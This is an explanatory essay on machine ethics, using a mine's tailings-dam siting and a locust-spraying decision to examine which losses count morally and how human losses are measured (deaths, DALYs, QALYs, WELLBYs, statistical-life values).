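# How a robot might weigh human lives against environmental harm in mining and farming

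## The decisions at issue and what weighing them requires of a machine

Machines in mining and farming may have to choose between putting people at risk and damaging ecosystems or other living things. How a machine should compare the two is a question for machine ethics, the study of how moral considerations can enter a machine's choices, and it also draws on environmental ethics and the economics of risk. Two imaginary decisions serve as examples throughout.

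The first decision is where a mine should store its tailings, the slurry of ground rock and water left after metal is extracted from ore. The mine has to keep the slurry permanently, usually behind a dam. A planning system has two sites to choose from. One is above a village. The dam there will most likely never fail, but if it does, the slurry will run down onto people's houses. The other is an uninhabited valley with a wetland in it. Storing the waste there endangers nobody directly, but it is certain to bury the wetland and whatever lives in it.

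The second decision arises in a farming district, where a system of crop-spraying drones and their control software detects locusts gathering near the fields. Insecticide would probably stop the swarm before it reached the crops that feed the district, but it would also kill bees, beetles and other insects, and some of the birds that eat them. If the system doesn't spray, the wildlife survives and some families may go hungry, though the wind may instead carry the swarm elsewhere and spare the crops.

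The losses in these cases differ in kind. A drowned villager and a vanished population of marsh birds have no obvious unit in common, so anyone who called one loss "larger" would have to say by what measure. The losses also fall on different parties. The villagers can object, demand compensation or move away, but the wetland's animals cannot, and the people who profit from the metal may live on another continent. Some of the losses are also uncertain. At the mine, the choice is between a certain ecological loss and a small probability of many deaths. A planner that considered only the most likely outcome would always pick the village site, and on rare occasions that choice would kill many people. In the locust case, either choice can harm people, because insecticide can poison farm workers as well as insects.

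### Fixed answers and machines that compare

A designer can settle such a choice beforehand by building in rules, such as never storing waste above houses or never spraying within a set distance of open water. Alternatively, the designer can enable the machine to compare options case by case. The philosopher James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) helps to separate these two approaches.

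In Moor's terms, a machine is an ethical impact agent if its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, typically about safety, built into their design. Moor's examples include a device that warns a pilot of another aircraft on a collision path and a cash machine that checks for available funds before paying out. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (their thoughts are about things), as normal adult humans do.

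In Moor's terms, every haul truck is an impact agent. A truck that stops when its sensors detect a person is an implicit ethical agent, and so is a sprayer with a fixed no-spray strip along streams. The planning system at the mine has to be an explicit ethical agent, because one fixed rule protecting villages and another protecting wetlands would leave it no permitted site. To choose a site, it must resolve the conflict between those rules, as explicit agents do, but it does not need to be conscious.

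Moor illustrates explicit agents with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Moor objected that a robot that applied the law thoroughly would keep interfering with people's plans, because most plans carry some risk. The law also gives no weight to nature. A robot that planned a mine under this law would bury even a rare wetland to spare the villagers a slight risk. It would presumably then close the mine, because mining also puts people at risk.

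The classification has a similar gap. Moor describes ethical impact as harm or benefit to humans, so a machine that drained a remote wetland without affecting anybody would, on a literal reading, have no ethical impact. Human-centred and nature-centred ethics disagree about whether such damage matters in itself, and a definition should not settle that disagreement. The gap was typical of the field. In *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017) found that robot ethics had given almost no attention to environmental uses of robots. Their own classification concentrates on robots for environmental research and protection. They mention that agricultural robots have significant environmental effects but then set them aside.

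Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit agents, which have a built-in answer, and explicit agents, which compare options, may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Crop sprayers illustrate this. One model keeps a fixed distance from streams. A better one widens the distance when the wind rises. A third estimates the harm to the stream and the harm to the crop, and picks the smaller. The third model clearly compares, but someone still had to supply the weights. If the software multiplies dead fish by one number and lost grain by another, whoever chose those numbers settled much of the answer in advance.

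Simple machines that compare options already exist. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates what its possible actions would lead to. According to the article, it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. But the fact that outcomes are easier to program is no evidence that they are all that matters. A mining company could end up with a robot that judges actions only by their consequences merely because its engineers knew how to build a simulator.

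Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that Moor's weaker kinds of agent are not agents at all. If so, people are presumably to blame for a burst dam, never software. Even then, anyone or anything that weighs the village against the wetland needs the same information about both.

### Split-second choices and planning choices

Discussions of machine ethics often focus on emergencies, such as a driverless car that must hit one person or another, and mines have emergencies too. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) reports a simulation of truck collisions at an open-pit mine that was based on US mine accident records. The simulation put the probability of a collision during a morning shift at 0.209 with human drivers and 0.017 with a fully autonomous fleet. Those figures depend on assumptions about how rarely autonomous trucks fail, and they have not been confirmed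 in the field.

A truck's response in the second before a collision matters enormously to the person in front of it but almost never causes significant ecological loss, since braking does not harm a wetland. Designers can therefore set the truck's response in advance, creating what Moor calls a designed reflex.

Serious ecological losses, by contrast, result from decisions about where a company digs, where it puts its roads and waste, which chemical a farm uses and over how many hectares. People make these decisions hours, months or years before any machine moves, so there is time to run models, look for a third site and ask the villagers what they think. The locust decision is the more urgent of the two examples, but even there the system has hours or days, so an emergency reflex would be inappropriate.

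Some planning choices are built into a robot's automatic responses. A weed sprayer may open and close its nozzles many times a minute, and each spray matters little. Over a season, though, the threshold for opening a nozzle determines how much herbicide lands on the field. DJI Agriculture (2026), the farm-drone business of the Chinese manufacturer DJI, says that spraying only the weedy patches saves up to 35% of the herbicide. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much crop loss to accept across thousands of hectares in exchange for using less herbicide.

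### What machines decide in 2026

Haul trucks, which carry rock out of the pit, are the most common automated machines in mining. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) tracked 5,684 autonomous haul trucks on surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The trade outlet Mining Technology had earlier reported totals of 2,080 for July 2024 and 3,832 for July 2025, with a forecast of close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, which the industry passed more than four years early. Nearly all of the growth since July 2025 was in China, while the count elsewhere rose by about a hundred.

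The total includes trucks that are "autonomous-ready", so some of them may still have drivers. Other counts differ. In *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues give a coal association official's count of more than 4,000 autonomous vehicles in China's open-pit coal mines in 2025, up from 88 in 2020. GlobalData counted 2,090 in all Chinese surface mines in July 2025. Manufacturers publish their own figures, but the trade publication Skillings warns against adding them up, because some cover trucks in service, others trucks delivered and others trucks under contract. "Several thousand" is a safe estimate, but any more exact figure depends on which trucks are counted as autonomous.

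Automated drills are scarcer. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 426 in June 2026, again including machines that only have the technology installed. The equipment is also concentrated at a few mines. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* covers almost 300 mines with autonomous, autonomous-ready or remotely operated machines, and ten of those mines have 30% of the equipment.

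The largest figures for farm robots are for drones. DJI Agriculture counted over 600,000 of its own in use by the end of 2025, along with more than 600,000 trained operators. With roughly one trained person per drone, this is far from a fleet that picks its own targets. FreshPlaza's *China reports global growth in agricultural drone use* puts the work done by Chinese farm drones in 2024 at more than 173 million hectares. *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), records sales of nearly 19,500 agricultural robots in 2024. The federation's figures come from a sample of suppliers, and in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) it strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's, so they cannot show a trend.

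The decisions that these machines take are narrow. At an open-pit coal mine in Shuozhou, in northern China, Chen and colleagues describe a system that supports vehicle scheduling, fuel monitoring, collision prevention and the tracking of workers' locations. Singh describes a concept drill, unveiled in Finland in September 2026, that has no cabin, finds its own way around the mine, changes its own drill bits and classifies the people and equipment near it. Skillings lists the work that remains for people: remote operation, maintenance, data analysis, safety assurance. Choosing where the waste goes remains a matter for companies and the authorities that license them, and a farmer or a locust-control agency decides whether to spray. (The seabed collector Eureka III, which a later section describes, comes closer to making an ecological choice.)

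The two examples are therefore somewhat ahead of current practice, though perhaps not by much. Rollins, a writer for Skillings, sees mining automation moving from driverless trucks to coordinated systems that run a whole mine, which are closer to the planning decisions. The most likely early form is software that recommends a site to a person who then approves it. Whether that counts as a robot depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* reserves the word for physical machines that move, while Moor includes software and does not exclude a computer that only gives ethical advice. The wider definition is more useful here because weighing lives against environmental harm involves the same comparison whether the result moves a truck or appears on a planner's screen.

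Even a system that is good at comparing harms might not be the right one to decide. Moor points out that even if a robot could competently choose a person's next meal, she would still prefer, with good reason, to choose it herself. People who would live below a dam have a much stronger claim of the same kind.

### Terms and steps

Human loss means death, injury or illness of people that an option causes or makes more likely. Ecological loss means damage that an option does to non-human organisms, species or ecosystems. Neither term covers the loss to a family that stays healthy but has to abandon its ancestral land, or to a farmer who loses only money. A real decision would have to account for these losses too.

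A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is useful for something else. A wetland that filters a town's drinking water has instrumental value, and burying it may make people ill. That illness is a human loss, so it belongs on the same side of the comparison as the risk to the village. After a planner has listed every such effect on people, there is still something left to count if the wetland, or the life in it, also has intrinsic value. The distinction also guards against double counting, as when a system enters the lost filtering once as illness and again as damage to nature.

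The comparison has seven steps, and an answer at one step can change or remove a later one. For example, someone who thinks that only people matter for their own sake will still measure the damage to the wetland, but only to trace its effects on people. Someone who denies that both losses can be measured on one scale needs a decision rule that works without a trade-off rate.

1. Decide what counts for its own sake: people only, or also individual animals, species, the wetland as a whole.
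2. Measure each loss. For the village this means the chance that the dam fails and the number of people it would kill or injure; for the wetland, its area, its condition and the species that live there.
3. Ask whether a single scale can hold both losses. Two things can be comparable, so that one is worse, without sharing a unit.
4. Set a trade-off rate, the amount of ecological loss that counts as equal in badness to one unit of human loss.
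5. Choose a decision rule. Adding up the weighted losses is one rule. Others forbid certain options outright, or consult the ecological loss only to break ties.
6. Allow for doubt, both about the facts (will the swarm come this way?) and about whether the weights are right.
7. Build the result into a machine, and check that the machine does what its designers meant it to do.

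## Deciding which losses count for their own sake

Before a planning system can measure losses, somebody has to decide which ones to include. The villagers below the dam obviously belong on the list. The marsh birds, the reeds, or the wetland as a whole may belong there too, depending on which of them have moral standing. A thing has moral standing if a decision-maker must consider its good for its own sake, not merely because somebody else would miss it.

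Environmental philosophers have defended four main views about what has moral standing, or matters for its own sake: only humans, all sentient beings (those that can feel pleasure or pain), all living things, or species and ecosystems as well. None of these views settles how much each thing matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* calls this moral significance and distinguishes it from moral standing. A reed could have standing yet count for far less than a child.

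Two cases help distinguish the answers. In *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, Richard Routley (1973) imagined the last person alive after a worldwide catastrophe, who uses the time left to destroy every other living thing. No human will ever suffer from it, yet most people feel that the last person does wrong. In the second case, rabbits have damaged Australian ecosystems so badly that many environmentalists think people ought to kill them, although each rabbit is only feeding itself. Reactions to such cases are weak evidence, since a person who enjoys shooting animals may not share them, but the cases show what each answer commits its holder to.

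### Only humans

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for the human-only answer. He argued that people can owe duties only to rational beings, because only rational beings can set their own ends and live by moral rules. Animals, plants and rivers are not rational, so nobody owes them anything. Svoboda, in *Duties Regarding Nature*, links Kant's near-absence from environmental ethics to this restriction. Kant still condemned cruelty to a dog, because he thought it hardens a person in dealing with other people. Battaglia (2026) explains in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* that, on this account, kindness to animals is a duty humans owe to themselves.

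The last man is a serious problem for Kant's followers, because even if felling the last tree makes him callous, he has nobody left to mistreat. John Passmore and Thomas Hill replied that he falls short of an ideal of human excellence, and so harms himself. Attfield (2008) reports in *The Ethics of the Environment* that other philosophers were unconvinced, because something must make the act vandalism to begin with. That seems right. Kicking over a heap of gravel is not vandalism, so if felling the last tree is, the difference presumably has something to do with the tree.

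Rationality is also an awkward test, since newborn babies fail it. A defender can answer that all humans count simply because they are human, but Routley called that "human chauvinism", an unargued loyalty to one's own class. Defining "moral" so that it applies only to humans doesn't help either. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, pointed out that ordinary usage doesn't restrict the word that way, so the definition assumes what it should prove.

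The human-only list can include people who do not exist yet. Tailings stay in place permanently, so the planner has to consider whoever lives below the dam in two hundred years. The philosopher Derek Parfit identified a difficulty with this, called the non-identity problem. A mine changes who moves to a district and who has children with whom, so most of those later villagers would never have existed without it, and it is hard to see how they could complain of it. One reply is that people will live there, and whoever they are, they will have an interest in not drowning if the dam fails.

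Some philosophers think this list is all environmental policy needs, because clean water, fertile soil and wild places matter so much to people, now and later, that duties to humans justify protecting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) also describes a "cynical" variant, in which people have a human-centred reason to think in nature-centred ways from day to day, because they will then take better care of what keeps them alive. Holders of the cynical view may have to hide their real reason, even from themselves. A designer whose only aim was to protect people could similarly program a planner to treat wetlands as valuable for their own sake. This would require no self-deception, but the villagers could fairly object if the published reasons for a decision were not the designer's real ones.

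Machine builders may count only human losses for their own sake without deciding to. Battaglia argues that the European approach to AI ethics, which stresses trustworthy systems and fundamental rights, tends to put human values first when it deals with environmental effects. A mining company that took its checklist from that approach could easily list only human losses.

### All sentient beings

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham proposed a different test. He argued that what matters about a being is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) starts its survey of what might have value besides humans from Bentham's remark.

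Peter Singer turned the test into the best-known argument for animals. He argues that suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it and that equal interests deserve equal consideration. Giving an interest less weight because of its owner's species is, in his view, as arbitrary as doing so because of race or sex. Many animals can suffer, so their interests count equally with similar human interests. Equal consideration can still lead to different treatment. Pigs have a strong interest in avoiding pain but none in voting, so denying them a ballot doesn't wrong them.

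Tom Regan reached a similar list by different reasoning. He held that every "subject-of-a-life", a being with beliefs, desires, memory and some sense of its future, has moral standing and rights. The two philosophers disagree about an experiment that would hurt half a dozen pigs and spare a few dozen people pain. Singer's reasoning supports it if the benefits are certain and large enough, but Regan's forbids it. A machine that followed Singer would add up interests, while one that followed Regan would have to rule out some options regardless of the totals.

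The sentience test makes the list depend on unsettled biology. Owe and colleagues cite some scientific agreement that vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) have pleasant and unpleasant experiences. That is enough to put the marsh birds, fish and frogs on the list. Whether insects have such experiences is an open question. The answer matters a great deal in the locust case because, if locusts can suffer, the sprayer's victims include the swarm itself, which may number many millions. How much an insect's suffering should count against a person's is a question of measurement, which welfare weights address.

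Many environmentalists object that this answer misses what they care about most. If only conscious individuals matter, the last surviving panda is owed no more than a pet cat. The cull of rabbits is also hard to defend, because the plants it saves feel nothing. Defenders of animals reply that they can care about habitats without giving habitats moral standing, since animals need somewhere to live. Singer's reasoning could support a cull if the rabbits would otherwise strip the land and starve along with the other grazing animals, but not if the only aim were to save a rare orchid.

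The last man thought experiment shows the same gap. In The Ethics Centre's version, *Thought experiment the last man on earth*, he kills painlessly, so there is no suffering to object to. Singer can still count the good experiences that the animals would have had. But if the animals are already dead when the man cuts down the last tree, nothing that could feel has lost anything. Anyone who still thinks the act is wrong has to add something other than feeling creatures to the list of things that count for their own sake.

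### All living things

Paul Taylor (1986) argued that every organism is a "teleological center of life", meaning that its activity tends towards its own growth, survival and reproduction, whether or not it is aware of them. This activity can go well or badly for the organism, so the organism has a good of its own. Taylor held that anything with a good of its own has inherent worth, and that all organisms have this worth equally.

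Kenneth Goodpaster gave the most persuasive argument that a good can matter even if nobody feels it, which McShane (2014) sets out in detail in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited*. Pleasure and pain evolved because they steered animals towards what kept them alive and away from what threatened them. An amoeba steers itself in the same way with chemical signals. Goodpaster borrowed a description of pleasure as only "the applause which signals a job well done". If the job is what matters, then a being that does it without feeling pleasure should count too.

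The philosopher Mary Anne Warren objects that if a plant doesn't care what happens to it, no one else has a reason to care on its behalf. Taylor's defenders reply that something can be good for a creature that neither wants nor understands it. A worming tablet is good for a cat with worms, even though the cat doesn't know what worms are and would refuse the tablet. This example supports the case for plants less than it seems to, because a reed, unlike the cat, won't feel better afterwards. Bernard Williams and John O'Neill further object that "good for" may only describe how an organism works. HIV also thrives in certain conditions, but nobody thinks that is a reason to provide them.

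Taylor's answer is also demanding. Taylor's rules for conflicts of interest protect a weed from a gardener who wants a tidy border, because the weed's interest in staying alive is basic and the gardener's interest is not. Every spray from a weeding robot would therefore need a justification. Robin Attfield and Gary Varner avoid this by ranking organisms, with people well above plants. Critics then ask what difference moral standing makes to a plant if people may still eat it, weed it and walk on it. One possible reply is that even a very small weight rules out pointless destruction, such as the last man's.

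A planner almost needs the ranking, because a spadeful of wetland mud holds more microbes than there are people on Earth. If each microbe counted as much as a person, the villagers would barely affect the total. Taylor's answer explains why felling the last tree is wrong, but only in the way that felling any other tree for no reason is wrong. On this view, being the last of its kind gives the tree no extra weight, and a rare orchid in the cull counts as one plant.

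### Species and ecosystems

The American forester Aldo Leopold wanted ethics to cover "the land", meaning soils, waters, plants and animals together. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he described energy rising from the soil through plants and animals and returning to it when they die. He argued that ecology shows the land to be a community that includes people, and that its members owe respect to the community as well as to one another. He concluded that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the ...", and wrong when it tends otherwise.

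Critics replied that descriptive facts, such as how energy flows through a marsh, don't show that anyone ought to protect the marsh. J. Baird Callicott, Leopold's leading interpreter, answered that this misreads the argument. In his account, moral concern begins in feelings such as sympathy and loyalty, which humans evolved because they lived in groups. Once people understand that they also belong to an ecological community, those feelings can extend to it. *How Ecological Collectives Are Morally Considerable* traces this approach from David Hume through Charles Darwin to Leopold, and claims support for it from recent research on how morality evolved. An obvious difficulty with this approach is that many people know some ecology and still feel nothing for a swamp.

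Holmes Rolston argued for the value of species without appealing to feelings. If collectors wiped out a rare butterfly to raise the price of the specimens they already owned, he argued, they would destroy a line of descent with its own history and all the forms it might still have produced. That loss would be greater than the deaths of the same number of common butterflies. On this view, the last tree of a species is special because its death would end such a line.

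Leopold's maxim easily justifies the cull, but it seems to justify too much if it is treated as the supreme moral principle, as Callicott treated it in 1980. He held that only the community had value for its own sake, and that its members mattered for what they contributed to it. If white-tailed deer were destroying a forest, people had a duty to shoot some of them. But people are also members of the community and have done far more damage than deer, so the principle, applied consistently, seemed to require culling people too. Regan called this "environmental fascism", and most readers took the implication as proof that Callicott had made a mistake somewhere.

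Callicott then changed the theory to say that both individuals and communities have value for their own sake, and that people belong to several communities at once, nested like a family within a town. Two principles rank the resulting duties. Duties to older and closer communities come before duties to newer and more distant ones, and duties that protect strong interests come before duties that protect weak ones. Y. S. Lo pointed out that the two principles can conflict and that Callicott was tacitly letting the strength of the interest decide. Callicott later accepted the point.

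At the mine, the revised theory gives a fairly clear ordering. The villagers' interest in staying alive is as strong as an interest can be, and they belong to the human community, so their safety comes before the wetland. The shareholders also belong to the human community, but their interest in a slightly cheaper site is weak, so the wetland could come before it. The theory gives much less guidance on how to weigh a very small chance of deaths against the certain and total loss of the wetland, because neither principle refers to probability.

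The revision probably does not answer Regan, because it spares people but still lets deer be killed for the good of the whole. In *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems*, Animal Ethics objects that environmentalists who accept killing deer for this reason, but not people, are assuming that humans come first. Callicott answers that people have closer ties with each other than with deer, but closeness is a risky basis for ethics, because a racist can claim closer ties with some people than with others. And if human ties nearly always win, the theory moves back towards the human-only answer. Callicott also warned against expecting much precision from the land ethic, which is reasonable advice for a person, but a programmer has to specify something precise.

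### Can an ecosystem have a welfare?

People describe wetlands as healthy or sick, and say that they recover. If these descriptions are literally true, a planner can list harm to a wetland the same way it lists harm to a villager. If they are only figures of speech, the loss of the wetland is either a loss to its inhabitants or bad in some way that involves no victim.

In 1972 Christopher Stone, an American law professor, proposed giving trees and other natural objects standing in court, as corporations already had. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that an advocate can represent only something that has interests. Lawrence Johnson later argued that species and ecosystems do have interests, because they have life processes that work together and can succeed or fail. In his view, interests depend on such processes rather than on awareness, since breathing oxygen is in a child's interest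 even if the child has never heard of oxygen.

Johnson's argument starts from the same point as Taylor's, so those who give moral standing to every organism but to nothing larger need a reason to stop there. Harley Cahen gave one in 1988, and John Basl has since defended a similar position. They argue that an ecosystem's apparent goals are by-products of what its members do.

1. A thing that feels nothing can have interests only if it has goals.
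2. A result is a goal only if it helps to explain why the thing has the parts and habits that produce it. Hearts pump blood, and they exist because the pumping helped earlier animals to survive. Hearts also thump, but no animal has a heart because of the noise, so the thump is a by-product.
3. In living things that nobody designed, natural selection supplies this kind of explanation.
4. Ecosystems do not reproduce as organisms do, so selection has not given them traits in this way.
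5. An ecosystem's tendency to stay stable or to recover is therefore a by-product, and it gives the ecosystem no interests.

After a flood, a marsh can recover in a few years as reeds sprout from buried stems, their stalks slow the water, and silt settles among them. Each reed grows as it does because growing that way helped its ancestors leave offspring. Nothing in the process happens because it restores the marsh, even though the recovery looks like an animal healing. The weak point of the argument is the fourth premise, which is a claim about biology. If selection sometimes acted on whole communities, some ecosystems might have goals, though mainstream evolutionary theory explains adaptations mainly at levels below the community.

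McShane answers the objection differently. Biologists no longer treat "the unit of selection" as one thing. They distinguish what gets copied (genes), what interacts directly with the environment (organisms, groups and perhaps ecosystems), and what displays the resulting adaptations (species or genes, depending on the author). The objection requires a category that includes all organisms and excludes all wholes, and none of these does.

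McShane also denies that evolutionary history determines what is good for anything. A habit that helped an animal's ancestors may kill it in a changed climate, and then nobody would call the habit good for the animal. John Basl and Ron Sandler add a puzzle: if evolutionary history did determine what is good for a thing, a natural bacterium would have interests, but an exact copy built by engineers would have none, because it has no evolutionary past. Finally, the line between individuals and wholes is blurred even in people, whose bodies house thousands of species of bacteria that help run their metabolism and immune systems.

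These are good points, but they weaken Taylor's position more than they support the case for the wetland's welfare. If evolutionary history cannot establish what is good for a reed, the reed's welfare needs some other basis, and a sceptic may conclude that neither the reed nor the marsh has any welfare. McShane accepts that the criticisms remove an obstacle to ecosystem welfare without proving that it exists. Proof would require a fact about the marsh that shows what is good for it, rather than what people like about it.

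The ecologist Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, doubts that anyone will find such a fact. A marsh can function well, in the sense of being stable or resilient, but so can an engine, and servicing an engine does not benefit it. If "integrity" means good functioning, then it is not a form of welfare. If it means something more, its defenders have to explain how a system with no single subject can be better or worse off. Newman also rejects some popular arguments that a marsh has value for its own sake. The fact that its birds have such value does not show that the marsh does, since a whole need not share the properties of its parts. Producing birds only makes the marsh useful.

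On balance, the case for ecosystem welfare looks weak, but the loss of the wetland can still count for its own sake. McShane mentions that we could give up the assumption that whatever is good must be good *for* someone. The wetland's existence might then simply be a good thing, as some people think a cathedral's is. Anyone who takes this view has to explain why it is good and how its loss compares with harm to beings that do have a welfare.

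Which account of the marsh's value the planner uses matters if the company offers to build a new wetland elsewhere. Robert Elliot holds that part of nature's value lies in having evolved naturally, with an unbroken link to the distant past. Even a perfect replica would lack that, so the planner would still have to list a loss. Someone who values the marsh only for its variety of species could accept the replica if the species actually settled there. Newman would question Elliot's premise, because calling something natural does not by itself show that it is valuable.

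### Value that depends on people and value that does not

All four answers are compatible with two different ideas of where value comes from. Owe and colleagues call a moral theory object-based if it holds that certain things are valuable regardless of how many people agree. Bentham, for example, thought that suffering was bad and that anyone who disagreed was mistaken. A subject-based theory starts from what some group of subjects values, as a democracy does. It holds that satisfying the subjects' moral views is good in itself, and that whatever those views hold valuable for its own sake gains a status through them. If one citizen values ecosystems for their own sake and another values handkerchiefs for theirs, both gain some status.

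The planner can therefore include a wetland on its list if people value it for itself, even if no one has proved that the wetland has a welfare. Owe and colleagues cite surveys in which 82% of adults in Ohio and 81% in the United States as a whole said that wildlife has intrinsic value. Among Swedish adults, only 4% gave animal welfare no value of its own, while 49.3% valued it equally with human welfare and 3.2% valued it more. People may give nature less weight when a dam threatens their own homes than they do in a questionnaire, but these figures make it hard to defend a human-only list by appealing to public opinion.

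Newman compares value of this kind with the value of a painting. Slashing a painting may wrong the people who love it, but it does not wrong the canvas. If the wetland's value is like that, burying it wrongs the people who care about it, and the reason to protect it weakens if they stop caring. Newman thinks conservationists often want a stronger kind of value, one that gives everyone a duty regardless of what they value. *Strengthening responsibilities to face global crises* (2026) presents the Conguillío Statement, in which 33 ecologists ask others in their field to consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems. Newman objects that the statement never specifies which kind of value it means, although the stronger kind needs a defence that nobody has yet given.

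The two ideas lead to different judgments of the last man. In an object-based theory that gives trees value, he destroys something valuable even though no one else is left. In a subject-based theory, the only remaining subject wants the trees gone. A defender of the subject-based theory could reply that the views of people alive now are the ones that count, and that these people care what happens to the world after them. That reply works, but the result then depends heavily on whose views are counted. At the mine, somebody would have to choose whether to ask the villagers, the country's citizens, or everyone who buys the metal, and each group might value the marsh differently.

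Object-based theories do not need a poll, but someone still has to choose the theory, and the people choosing have their own views. Under either approach, adding more things to the list of what is intrinsically valuable does not by itself resolve conflicts between them. Newman describes a rainforest reserve whose managers forbid hunting and clearing for the forest's own sake, while an Indigenous community that has lived there for generations depends on both. Calling the forest and the community's way of life intrinsically valuable does not determine which should take priority.

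### What each answer puts on the list

The table applies the four answers to the mine and the locust swarm, and adds a row for the subject-based approach. Each of the first four rows keeps the losses in the rows above it, as Callicott's revised theory does for individuals. The village site also involves ecological loss on the longer lists, because a burst dam would smother the river below it.

| What counts for its own sake | Dam above the village | Waste in the wetland valley | Spraying or sparing the locusts |
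|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Possible deaths, injuries and illness, including among future villagers | Only harm that reaches people, such as illness from dirtier water | Hunger if the swarm takes the crops; poisoned farm workers if the drones spray |
| All sentient beings | Also livestock, fish and other animals in the path of the slurry | Also the birds, fish and frogs that would die or lose their home | Also poisoned birds; bees, beetles and the locusts themselves if insects can feel |
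| All living things | Also plants and microbes in the path of the slurry | Also every reed, moss and microbe under the waste | Also every insect, whether or not it can feel, and the plants that the swarm would eat |
| Species and ecosystems too | Also possible damage to the river as an ecosystem | Also the wetland itself, and any species that lives nowhere else | Also the decline of whole species or of the local web of plants, pollinators and birds |
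| Whatever the chosen people value for its own sake | Human losses, plus anything along the river that they value | The wetland or its wildlife, if they value it | Bees and birds very probably, locusts probably not |

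## Measuring the loss of human life, including deaths caused through the environment

People have moral standing on all of these views, so the planner has to measure human loss whichever one it adopts. The choice of unit matters because two planners with identical forecasts can choose opposite options if one counts deaths and the other counts years of life.

### Units of human loss

The simplest unit is a death. When nobody knows whether anyone will die, analysts use expected deaths:

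expected deaths = probability of the event × number of people it would kill

Suppose the dam above the village has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during its lifetime, and a failure would kill 200 people. That makes 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 expected deaths, so a thousand such dams would kill 200 people on average. The expected number of deaths doesn't show that all 200 would die together in one village, so the planner should keep the probability and the death toll as well as their product.

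A count of deaths leaves out injury and illness, and it gives a child's death the same weight as the death of someone aged ninety. The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) addresses both points:

DALYs = (deaths × years each victim had left) + (cases of illness × duration in years × disability weight)

Years of life lost, the first part of the formula for disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), is also used as a measure on its own. The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, and researchers derive it from surveys in which people compare health conditions. If insecticide kills one farm worker who would have lived another 40 years, and makes 100 others ill for a tenth of a year with a weight of 0.2, the loss is 40 + (100 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 42 DALYs.

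Health services more often use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which counts years gained:

QALYs = years lived × quality weight

Here 1 stands for full health and 0 for death. If treatment lets a poisoned worker live ten years at 0.8 instead of four years at 0.5, it gains 8 − 2 = 6 QALYs.

None of these units registers the misery of a healthy family that has to leave its village. Measures of life satisfaction do. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and a change of one point for one person for one year is a wellbeing-year, or WELLBY:

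WELLBYs = people affected × change in points × years

If the mine resettles 500 villagers and their satisfaction falls by half a point for four years, the loss is 1,000 WELLBYs. Comparing that with a death requires assuming a level of satisfaction at which a life is no better for the person than no life at all. Someone at 7 with 40 years left loses 280 WELLBYs by dying if that level is 0, and 200 if it is 2. The resettlement is then as bad as about three and a half to five such deaths. Nobody has a good way to find the right level, and many people would reject the comparison whatever the level.

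Economists put deaths into money through the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = what people will pay for a small cut in risk ÷ size of the cut

If each of 100,000 people would pay $92.40 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9.24 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. Most estimates of it come from surveys or from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The name is misleading because nobody in this calculation has agreed to die for $9.24 million. The figure reflects how people trade money for small changes in risk, and it is a poor guide to what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

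### Deaths and life-years can rank two options differently

Suppose spraying the locusts would fatally poison six farm workers in their sixties, each with about 20 years left. Without spraying, losing the crop would lead to the deaths of three small children, each with about 70 years left.

| Option | Deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spray | 6 | 120 |
| Do not spray | 3 | 210 |

A system that minimises deaths leaves the locusts alone, while one that minimises lost life-years sprays. Both use the same forecasts, so better data would not settle the disagreement. Spraying would have to kill eleven workers before it lost more life-years than leaving the locusts alone. Converting to money only hides the choice between counting deaths and counting life-years, because a single value of a statistical life for everyone gives the same ranking as the first, and a single value per life-year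 gives the same ranking as the second.

### Official values and recent US practice

The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends a central value of $9.24 million per statistical life, in 2017 dollars. Frank (2024), in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, applied this value to infant deaths after bat populations collapsed. The US Department of Transportation uses a higher value, $13.7 million for 2024. Britain's Treasury has also priced life satisfaction, at £13,000 per wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) in 2019 prices.

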